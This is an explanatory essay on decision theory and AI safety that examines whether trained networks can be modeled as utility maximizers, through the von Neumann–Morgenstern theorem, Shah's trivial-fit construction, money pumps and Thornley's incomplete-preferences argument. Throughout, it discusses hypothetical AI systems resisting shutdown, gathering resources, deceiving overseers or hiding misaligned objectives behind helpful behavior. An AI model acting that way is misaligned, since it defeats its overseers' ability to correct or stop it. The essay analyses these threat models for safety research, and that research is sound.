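# Modeling trained AI systems as maximizers of a fixed utility function: what the model assumes

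## What it means to call a trained system a utility maximizer

Much of the writing on advanced artificial intelligence describes a capable system as an agent with a goal, and makes that idea precise with a concept from economics called a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected-utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Decision theorists developed the idea mainly to describe how a rational person should choose, but writers on AI use it to predict whether a system, often one that nobody has built yet, will resist being shut down, gather resources or deceive the people in charge of it.

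These forecasts now mostly concern neural networks, which engineers train rather than write line by line, and nobody writes a utility function into them. Whether a trained network can be described as a utility maximizer, and what would make that description accurate, depends on assumptions that the mathematics leaves open.

### A choice between two lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* introduces utilities with an example about three holidays. A traveler likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. That ranking does not settle what she should choose when outcomes are uncertain, so we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives her Cardiff if she wins and Amsterdam if she loses. Suppose she is indifferent between the two when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's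 utility is 0.75.

Suppose a booking program chooses by these numbers. It can have Bangkok for certain, which is worth 0.75, or a lottery with a 60 percent chance of Cardiff and a 40 percent chance of Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the program books Bangkok. If Bangkok's utility were 0.5, the order of the three cities would be the same, but the program would take the lottery. Its choices therefore depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, but not on the zero point or the unit. Rescaling the utilities so that Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5 puts Bangkok at 4 and leaves every choice the same.

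The program's policy is the rule, however implemented, that turns what it has observed (here, the offers) into actions (the bookings). A terminal or final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. If the program also orders a taxi to the airport, the taxi is an instrumental goal, valued only as a means to the holiday. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), from the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes final goals as the ones toward which an agent tailors everything else it does. A fixed terminal goal also stays the same across contexts and over time.

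### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which agents can be described as utility maximizers. They considered an agent that ranks lotteries over a given set of outcomes, and they put four conditions on the ranking.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A.
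- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

An agent's ranking of lotteries meets all four conditions if and only if it matches their order by expected utility under some utility function. This is a representation theorem, which means it shows that choices meeting the conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility.

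People sometimes make choices that violate the conditions. In a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket, and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first case and the chance at $2,500 in the second. No utility function over sums of money yields both choices, because tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options each time and so, by independence, should not affect the choice. The theorem excludes this pair of choices only because the analyst decided in advance that outcomes are sums of money.

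The proof builds the utility function much as the holiday example did. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. Every other outcome gets the number p for which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The numbers are derived from the agent's choices, and von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as whatever makes the arithmetic of expectations work. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent stores these numbers or calculates with them.

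Concluding that the agent really has the utility function requires a further premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls the "Reality Condition". The entry describes this premise as controversial and cites several philosophers who point out that an agent can be representable by a utility function without having one. The same preferences can also be represented by a model in which the agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability and the agent does not maximize expected utility, so something other than the preferences has to favor one representation over the other.

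### What training leaves in the network

The imagined booking program had its utilities written into its code, so a programmer could change Bangkok from 0.75 to 0.5 and know which bookings would change. A trained network has no written-in utilities to edit. It consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which start out more or less arbitrary. A separate training program runs the network on examples, computes a loss (a penalty for wrong outputs) or a reward (a score for good results), and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have scored better, repeating this a great many times. The loss or reward is part of the training program, which engineers can delete after training without changing how the network runs.

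Reward shapes the network's parameters during training, but nothing in the trained network has to represent reward. Many different algorithms can score well on the same data. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) asks his colleagues, among other questions, which of these algorithms training selects.

Whether a trained network actually estimates expected reward can affect its choices on new kinds of offers. Suppose engineers train a booking network with rewards of 1 for Cardiff, 0.75 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam, and every training offer is a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam. Training might produce a network that estimates the expected reward of each option and takes the larger. It might equally produce one that chooses the Cardiff gamble only if the chance of Cardiff exceeds 75 percent. Except in ties, the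 two networks make the same booking on every training offer. Now suppose they are offered a 90 percent chance of Bangkok or a 70 percent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. The first network chooses the Cardiff gamble, since its expected reward is 0.70 compared with 0.675 for the Bangkok gamble, but the second chooses the Bangkok gamble because a 70 percent chance of Cardiff is below its threshold.

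"This system maximizes utility function U" can mean two things. The as-if reading is that U predicts the system's choices, whatever happens inside it. The mechanism reading is that something inside the system represents the values in U and uses them to select actions. Both booking networks satisfy the as-if claim across the training offers, but only the estimating one satisfies the mechanism claim. Economists have long accepted the weaker, as-if reading, since a theory can predict what people buy without modeling how they decide.

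An as-if description is reliable only for the kinds of choices it has been tested on. A utility function that fits a thousand holiday bookings gives no information about what the network would do if an engineer tried to switch it off. Predicting that requires either evidence about such choices or evidence that the network contains a mechanism that would also apply to them.

Some systems do contain such a mechanism. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, has a network that estimates how a position will turn out, and it uses those estimates to search for a move. Whether language models contain a comparable mechanism is an open question, and researchers disagree about what evidence could settle it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems both in inferring goals from behavior and in probing a network's internal states for them, and concludes that goal-directedness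 only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. On that view, calling a system a utility maximizer means little more than that it behaves as if it were one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from the concern that a system with misaligned internal objectives may behave helpfully because doing so serves those objectives, so good behavior becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable.

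### How the description became standard

Both readings appear in one of the founding texts. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro first appeals to the expected-utility theorem to argue that an agent must behave "as if" it maximizes expected utility, or else others can exploit it. Shortly afterwards he says it is critical for the system to have its utility function "explicitly represented" and to protect it. He reasons that early systems may have goals buried in their code, but a system that can rewrite itself, and can foresee that its later versions will do so too, has reason to state its present goals clearly so that those versions keep serving them. The argument covers systems that already pursue goals, because Omohundro starts by defining an intelligent system as one that is "attempting to accomplish some goal".

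The best-known version of this picture is in Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would still have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an agent that breaks the axioms can become a money pump, accepting each trade in a series that leaves it worse off. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a LessWrong post that builds on his explanation, states the strongest version of the view, that anyone with a consistent direction in which to steer the future "must be an expected utility maximizer". By 2018 the account of final and instrumental goals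 was settled enough to carry the names of Omohundro and Bostrom. Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) puts it to four tests, one of which is the messy case of human motivation.

Critics reply that describing a system as a utility maximizer assumes what the description is used to establish. The research group AI Impacts explains this objection in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) and credits it to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Whatever a system does, some utility function ranks that behavior above every alternative, so saying only that the system maximizes a utility function rules nothing out. To predict that a system will resist shutdown, one must assume a utility function about results in the world that shutdown would prevent. That assumption already implies that the system is goal-directed, meaning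 that its behavior is organized around bringing about certain outcomes and adapts when the route to them changes. Many defenders accept this logic and look for the missing premise elsewhere, chiefly in the fact that developers train systems to achieve results. AI Impacts expects some pressure toward coherence and goal-directedness in systems that already have preferences, but leaves open how strong that pressure is.

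### Four assumptions

Calling a trained system a maximizer of a fixed utility function assumes that its preferences concern outcomes, that one function covers every context, that the function stays the same over time, and that the system optimizes it competently. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes none of these assumptions, because it starts from a single, consistent ranking of whatever the analyst has listed as outcomes.

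A network trained to refuse certain requests may refuse them whatever the consequences, in which case the regularity is in the act rather than the outcome. An analyst can still describe the network as maximizing utility over outcomes by including the act in the outcome, so that "Cardiff, booked honestly" and "Cardiff, booked by a lie" count as different results. In the limit, the preferences are over histories (whole sequences of observations and actions) rather than world-states (snapshots of the world at one time). But the analyst then loses the basis for predicting that the system will lie whenever lying gets the better holiday, because that prediction depended on leaving the lie out of the outcome.

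Assuming a single utility function for all contexts is a strong assumption even for people. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that someone may compare one pair of cars by speed, another by safety and a third by looks, and that her preferences may then be circular without her being irrational. John Broome answers that if the context changes how she sees a car, the description of the car should include the context. For a language model that tutors a child in one conversation and repairs code in another, a single function means that the same trade-offs underlie its behavior in both. Broome's answer can be applied here too, but it again makes the utility-maximizer description easier to satisfy and less informative.

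Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal to make its promises credible to others, and he observes that people often seem happy to let their final values drift. He assumes an agent that already has a final goal and reasons about its own future, so his argument doesn't establish that training produces one. When he discusses predicting a system's behavior from its designers' intentions, he makes stability an explicit condition. One can predict that the system will pursue the goal its designers set if they can engineer it to pursue that goal stably.

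Competence is the easiest of the four to overlook in forecasts about superintelligent systems, which seem competent by definition. Existing systems make mistakes, and a mistake can look like a different goal. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone that leaves a pizza in highway traffic because its map mislabels the highway as the customer's address. An observer who sees only the landing could conclude that the drone prefers highways, or that it has the right goal but a false belief or poor planning. A realistic description has to allow for error, but an analyst who can attribute any amount of behavior to error can defend any utility function. Repeated trials help somewhat. If the drone lands on the same highway every time, it shows a consistent bias, which a different goal could also explain. If its landings are scattered across the city, there is little reason to think its goal is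 to land somewhere other than the customer's address.

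## Why every behavior maximizes some utility function

For any behavior, some utility function ranks that behavior above every alternative. The proof is short, and Rohin Shah published the version best known in AI safety in 2018. He was responding to an argument about systems much more capable than people. According to this argument, if such a system had inconsistent preferences that left it worse off, it could notice them at least as well as we could, so its behavior should look consistent to us and we should model it as an expected-utility maximizer. The argument's other premise is that expected-utility maximizers are dangerous. Shah accepted the model but denied that it implies anything about danger.

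### The construction and its repair

Suppose we know a system's entire policy, so that for any history h of observations and actions we know what it would do next. Shah defines a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so no other policy does better. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy does, so it works equally well for a chess program and for a program that always outputs the letter A.

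A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper containing the same construction pointed out a gap in the proof. The proof assumes that every policy runs for the same number of steps. If a system can prolong its own operation, breaking the rule once may give it many more steps in which to follow the rule.

Suppose the policy leads to shutdown after step 2, so following it earns 1 + 1 = 2. Suppose also that a different action at step 2 would keep the system running until step 10. If the system took that action and then went back to doing what the policy prescribes for its new situation, it would earn 1 at step 1, nothing at step 2, and 1 at each of the eight remaining steps, for a total of 9. The function that was supposed to fit the policy therefore gives a higher total for avoiding shutdown, which the policy doesn't do.

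The commenter's fix is to assign 0 to every step from the first deviation onward. Dodging the shutdown then yields 1, and accepting it yields 2. The same reasoning covers every other case, because if the system has followed the policy so far, the prescribed action adds at least 1, while a deviation adds nothing then or later. Shah agreed and said he had been imagining a process that never ends, for which either version works. If a policy chooses partly at random, one can assign 1 to every complete history it might produce and 0 to all others. The policy then maximizes expected utility, though some other policies do equally well.

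### The twitching robot

Shah's best-known example is a robot that only twitches. In discussion, he settled on a version with a random number generator connected to its motor controls. By the construction, this robot maximizes a utility function that assigns the highest value to its actual sequence of twitches.

One reader objected that such a robot could still be a threat, because a robot that wanted to keep twitching would have reason to guard its parts and gather resources. Shah agreed that a superintelligent system trying to maximize its twitching would be dangerous, but his robot isn't trying to do that. If it breaks down, it stops twitching, and the utility function that fits its behavior ranks breaking down at that exact moment above everything else.

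Suppose the robot twitches five times and then its battery runs out, with a charger within reach. The fitted function ranks this history above all others, including any in which the robot plugs itself in. A function that counts twitches ranks it well below a history in which the robot plugs itself in and twitches for another year. Both functions fit the robot's behavior while the battery lasts. But only a system that chose its actions by the twitch-counting function would have a reason to reach for the charger or to stop someone from unplugging it, because it would need power to keep twitching.

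A system could in principle contain an accurate model of how the world would respond to its actions and not use that model when it acts. Shah makes this point in reply to the objection that the robot is stupid and the forecasts concern intelligent systems. Anyone who says such a system wouldn't really be intelligent has made the pursuit of goals part of the definition of intelligence. Probably nobody would build such a system, as Shah agrees, but that is a claim about the people who build AI systems, and no theorem about preferences supports it.

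The construction therefore shows that we can't infer that a system will protect itself, gather resources or deceive us just because we can model it as an expected-utility maximizer. It also weakens the warning that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. Shah imagines a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and that mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. This function is slightly wrong, but the resulting harm is only a stubbed toe. The warning is much more plausible for a function that gets a broad concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality.

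The fact that every behavior maximizes some utility function doesn't show that trained systems lack goals. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. He also expects a system with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since a function has to be fairly simple to be represented explicitly. The fact also doesn't affect arguments based on how developers train systems. These include Yudkowsky's reply that training graded on results would weed out a preference for running in circles, and much of what Katja Grace wrote for AI Impacts.

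### Histories and world-states

Shah's function depends on the history, because whether an action earns 1 or 0 depends on what came before it and, in the repaired version, on whether the system has ever deviated. The construction therefore can't be used if utility may depend only on the world-state.

A traveler pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If her utility depends only on where she ends up and how much money she has left, and she prefers more money to less, the round trip can't maximize it, because she could have stayed where she was and kept the $150. But the trip can maximize a utility function that depends on the whole history, since she may value traveling the loop more than keeping the money.

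The restriction also restores some of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem's practical value, which is that it lets a short list describe many choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but a ranking needs only ten entries, and ten utilities determine every choice among infinitely many lotteries. This compression is lost when the outcomes are histories. A system with two possible actions at each of ten steps has 1,024 possible action sequences and will carry out one of them. The analyst has to write down the system's whole policy to specify the utility function that fits it.

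One commenter urged Shah to consider only utility functions over world-states that exclude the system's own actions. Shah replied that he would first want to know why an AI system's preferences should concern world-states. He thinks there are reasons to expect something like this, such as that people will want systems that get things done. But anyone who accepts one of those reasons already has an argument for goal-directed behavior without the theorem.

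Restricting utility functions to snapshots of the world is also too strict for some ordinary goals. An author may want to write a book that at least one person reads in each of the next thousand years. No snapshot could establish that this had happened, since the records for some years might be lost or forged. Similarly, a musician may want to play a whole song, not just play the last note with a false memory of playing the rest.

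In other respects, defining utility over world-states isn't strict enough. A full description of the world includes memories, diaries and computer logs, so histories that leave different traces produce different world-states. The traveler comes home older and with memories of Berkeley, and an analyst who counts those differences can justify her round trip again. Even with a coarser description, a utility function that gives every world-state the same number fits any behavior, because all the options tie. Excluding that function requires deciding how much indifference to allow. Systems also act on their beliefs, so any finite sequence of actions will look sensible under some set of starting beliefs, however peculiar.

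Another proposal is to treat histories as the same outcome unless they differ in some way that a person, a training process or anything else that selects among systems might respond to. These selectors are unlikely to respond to the exact order of a robot's random twitches, so histories that differ only in that order count as one outcome, and no utility function can assign a higher value to the order the robot happened to produce. This blocks the trivial fit, but it also makes the argument depend on empirical facts about what the selectors respond to, which the axioms don't provide.

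### Maurice's holidays

Philosophers had found the same difficulty in the theory of human rationality well before Shah wrote. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) concerns the view, derived from David Hume, that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, while an extreme Humean adds no such restriction.

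In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) works through Broome's example of a man called Maurice in detail. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because choosing home over the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, yet his explanation seems reasonable. The usual remedy, as with Temkin's cars, is to split one of the outcomes in two. Placing "home, without cowardice" at the top of his ranking and "home, out of cowardice" at the bottom removes the circle.

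But this remedy works for everyone. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can distinguish "A when the alternative was B" from "A when the alternative was C" and rank the first above B and the second below C. Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who cares only about his returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. Splitting "Fiat" in two makes Herb's ranking transitive as well. If outcomes may be divided this finely, nobody can violate the transitivity axiom.

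Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may draw his distinction. But this rule requires judging which preferences are reasonable, which a Humean refuses to do, so Broome concludes that the moderate position is unstable. Filipović doubts that the rule can be applied consistently. Suppose Maurice chooses the mountains because he would feel silly staying at home to watch a documentary about mountains after refusing to visit them. It is hard to say whether feeling silly is a good enough reason, and if it is, why Herb's hatred isn't.

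In *Rational preference* (1996), the philosopher James Dreier hopes to keep decision theory as an account of practical rationality, and he finds the Humean view attractive. Shah later found that the paper contained basically all the technical content of his own essay. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) reconstructs Dreier's solution, which is to ask Maurice whether he would rather go mountaineering or stay at home in a situation where Rome was the only alternative. Nobody could actually offer him this choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means refusing it. If Maurice prefers staying at home in that imagined case, the distinction between the two ways of staying at home matters to him, and his preferences are consistent. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't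 care, they are irrational.

Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, whose preferences form the same circle as Maurice's but for a different reason. She is homesick in Rome only when she knows she could have stayed at home. She may well fail the test designed for Maurice, although her preferences seem just as reasonable as his. Dreier could extend the test to every comparison of this kind, but then a person would need opinions about a great many impossible choices to count as rational. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes a description of the options that captures everything the agent cares about, and offers no way to tell whether a given description does so. Filipović goes further and suggests giving up the fine distinctions and requiring transitivity only in some domains.

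None of these solutions relies on observed choices alone. Broome's needs a standard of what is reasonable, and Dreier's needs answers to hypothetical questions. Someone who sees a trained network choose A over B, B over C, and C over A likewise can't tell from those choices alone whether the network is inconsistent or is responding to a difference between the situations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a similar procedure for moral theories. Act-consequentialism holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. To put almost any other moral theory into this form, philosophers rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. If lying is wrong in the original theory because God forbids it, lying is wrong in the consequentialist counterpart because outcomes in which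 the agent lies rank lower. Dreier has argued that the two are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Critics answer that the counterpart gives the same verdicts but loses the original theory's explanation of them. If outcomes must be ranked transitively, the procedure also can't reproduce a theory on which A is morally better than B, B than C, and C than A. Campbell Brown has argued that it can't reproduce a theory on which an agent sometimes has no permissible act.

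### Simpler functions and new predictions

Shah's function looks contrived, and an obvious response is to prefer simpler functions. The commenter who repaired the construction argued that a policy responding arbitrarily to every possible history would need a lookup table larger than the physical universe, so any system people can build must have more structure. Shah agreed with the broader point but noted that the twitching robot is easy to build and has no goal.

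Another respondent proposed a stricter test, under which a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models it as an expected-utility maximizer. For a robot that twitches steadily, a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is much shorter than one that simulates the world and works out which movement has the best consequences. With a chess program, by contrast, a person could compute the next move by hand from the source code, but would usually do better to ask what a player who wanted to win would do.

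On this approach, a utility function has to help predict behavior the analyst hasn't seen yet. The fitted function can't do that, because the analyst must know what the robot will do before writing the function down. One reader called it the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the gunman who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the holes.

Shah objects that the test may describe the observer better than the system. Many people without technical training find it easiest to predict their laptops by supposing that the laptops want something, but they have no reason to fear that their laptops will take over the world. His objection is strongest when "best model" means the best model available to a particular person. If a goal predicts a system's behavior accurately across many new situations, and no simpler account does as well, that is evidence about the system. For this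 reason, several numerical measures of goal-directedness guard against the trivial fit.

### Goals and competence

The arguments so far assume that the system is good at maximizing whatever it maximizes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They were studying how a machine might learn people's preferences from their behavior, but their formal argument applies to any policy. They split an agent into a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

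"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy. A chess player who loses every game might want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at it, or have no preference and move from habit. Watching more games can't show which explanation is right, because the theorem holds even for an observer who knows what she would do in every position.

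When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann test whether simplicity also helps to choose between accounts of an agent's behavior. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates its planner and reward function together, and they find that three absurd accounts are among the simplest.

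- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the policy regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is essentially Shah's construction.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

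Each of these accounts consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. Any correct account has to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible account from one in which the agent wants the exact opposite and plans perversely enough to behave the same way.

A sensible account of a human being is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so an account of what those people wanted would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim about length with examples but present it as a conjecture. The formal results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design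 one in which the sensible account is the shortest program.

Penalizing complicated utility functions may not rule out the trivial fit. If the penalty applies only to the utility function, the complexity can move into the planner, and a function that is zero everywhere has the lowest penalty. An analyst can prevent this by assuming a perfect planner, and the penalty then rules out most contrived functions. But the analyst then has to treat every mistake as something the system wanted, such as pizza on the highway in the case of Levine's delivery drone.

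Suppose an assistant knows a person's behavior completely, assumes nothing about how rational the person is, and acts on its best guess about what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure its failure by regret, the gap between the value it achieves and the most it could have achieved. Whatever the assistant does, it cannot rule out a regret of at least half the maximum possible.

People infer each other's aims and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation. The two hope a machine could infer the rest from a few such assumptions and enough data. Researchers who study a trained network can also examine its training record and internal computations, which the observer in Armstrong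 and Mindermann's argument never sees. If a network turned out to search ahead for positions it rates highly, as AlphaZero does, that would be evidence against the explanation that its planner ignores reward.

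## Arguments that capable agents must have consistent preferences

Shah's construction fits a utility function to any behavior after the fact. Defenders of coherence arguments go further, claiming that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept losses it could have avoided, so a capable agent will come to have consistent ones. The agent's own preferences determine what counts as a loss, so the argument doesn't assume anything about what the agent should want.

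### Three fruits and a penny

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and would pay a penny to swap any of these fruits for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and ten dollars. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers the new fruit. It has an apple again, but only $9.97. The trader can repeat the sequence, and after 333 rounds the agent has an apple and one cent.

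This is a money pump. The agent's strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The agent could have refused every trade and kept its ten dollars. The argument doesn't establish which fruit the agent should like best. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2019) makes this point with pizza toppings. Three toppings have at least six consistent orderings, and an agent with any of them would avoid paying for a series of trades that returns it to the topping it started with.

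The money pump supports the transitivity axiom, but in its basic form it only rules out cycles of strict preferences. Suppose the agent still prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, but is indifferent between apples and cherries. That violates transitivity without forming a cycle. The trader can offer a cherry plus half a cent for the apple, and the agent will accept because it values the two fruits equally and gets the half cent as well. The trader then charges a penny to swap the cherry for a banana and another to swap the banana for an apple, which leaves the agent a cent and a half poorer.

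This version works only if half a cent is enough to decide the agent's choice. An agent that has never settled how apples compare with cherries might keep its apple. The argument for transitivity therefore relies on the completeness axiom, which rules out such unsettled comparisons.

### Elliott Thornley's objection

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that the theorems this argument relies on do not exist. In his reconstruction, the argument starts from the premise that there are theorems showing that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. It then adds that sufficiently advanced agents won't pursue dominated strategies, and concludes that they will be representable as expected-utility maximizers.

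Thornley checks the usual candidates one by one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses, and neither does Savage's theorem, which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only the agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Philosophers have also offered money pumps for the individual axioms. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book has one for each, but as Thornley points out, the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

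Thornley argues that an agent forced to choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences, because it can lack a preference in two different ways. Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. A committee that acts only by unanimous vote can have gaps like this. If one member wants the egg and another wants the album, an extra dollar won't change either member's mind.

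Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to make it exploitable. Suppose an agent with these preferences can take the egg now or move on to a second choice, between the album and the egg minus one dollar. It doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it might move on. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar either, so it might then take the egg and lose the dollar. It would end up with something worse than the egg it could have had, even though it knew every offer in advance.

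The agent's preferences don't require it to do this. Thornley suggests that it follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has turned down the egg, the rule excludes the egg minus a dollar, so it takes the album. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which offers are coming, can reason backward from them and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose an agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. If it had preferred A to both, it would have taken A, so at least one of B and C is not worse than A. Now suppose the rule forbids B because B is worse than A, and the agent is left with C although it prefers B to C. Then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, which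 contradicts the earlier conclusion that at least one of the two is not.

Thornley compares his rule with one from an essay by John Wentworth, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. An agent following Wentworth's rule would never end up with the egg minus a dollar. But if someone offered to swap its egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it would refuse the first swap and miss the extra dollar.

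Thornley is interested in completeness partly because he hopes that incomplete preferences could help keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. If an agent is indifferent between being shut down today and running until Friday, a tiny benefit from running longer would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. If it instead has a preferential gap between the two, a small benefit needn't give it that reason.

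### Replies to Thornley

Shah answered with a small theorem. Suppose an agent can name the most it would pay to switch from any possible world to any other, and no series of switches that ends where it began costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to go from world 3 back to world 1, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money. Thornley accepted the result but noted that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah acknowledged that his theorem also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch, and that this assumption is questionable. He thought he had already made the same objection when he argued that coherence arguments can't show that an agent has preferences at all.

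Another critic found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a highly capable, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that wasn't obviously foolish. Commenters pointed to Wentworth's example of markets and to the effort of working out preferences. 1,000 outcomes make 499,500 pairs to compare. Settling the hard cases might take a hundred times as much thinking, and an agent that settled them arbitrarily could end up with circular preferences, which a trader could exploit.

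Gustafsson objects to the rule itself. He argues that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. The original egg is no longer available at the second choice, so having turned it down should not matter. Taking the cheaper egg at that point is therefore permissible, and if the whole sequence is irrational, the mistake must have been turning down the original egg. Gustafsson uses that conclusion to construct a money pump in which the agent's preferences force every step.

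Thornley replied that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, while coherence arguments in AI safety are supposed to predict what advanced systems will do. That prediction assumes that advanced systems ignore the options they have turned down. Thornley doubts this because remembering those options protects the systems from exploitation, and they may remember their choices better than people do. Gustafsson answered that an agent could get the same protection by having complete preferences. He is right, but the money pump doesn't show which of these two ways of avoiding the loss an agent would adopt.

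Some readers suspected that the rule makes preferences complete in practice, because after choosing the album over the egg, the agent behaves as though it prefers the album to the egg minus a dollar. Thornley agrees that this could eventually happen, but only after the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time. Until then, someone who knows a little about the agent's tastes can detect the gap. For example, the agent might choose the egg over the album, later swap the egg for the album at no cost, and then refuse to swap back for the egg plus a dollar. An agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album would have accepted that last trade.

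In practice, it is unclear who would run a money pump on a superintelligent system. Most of the examples require a trader who knows the agent's preferences and makes offers in the right order. Financial markets might punish circular trades, but an agent could learn to avoid them there without becoming consistent about everything else.

### Katja Grace on the pressure toward coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behavior could in principle be coherent, but thinks people often conclude too much from Shah's argument. Coherence may make a behavior less likely without ruling it out, which would still matter for predictions. Whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual beliefs and preferences as well as on what an observer sees.

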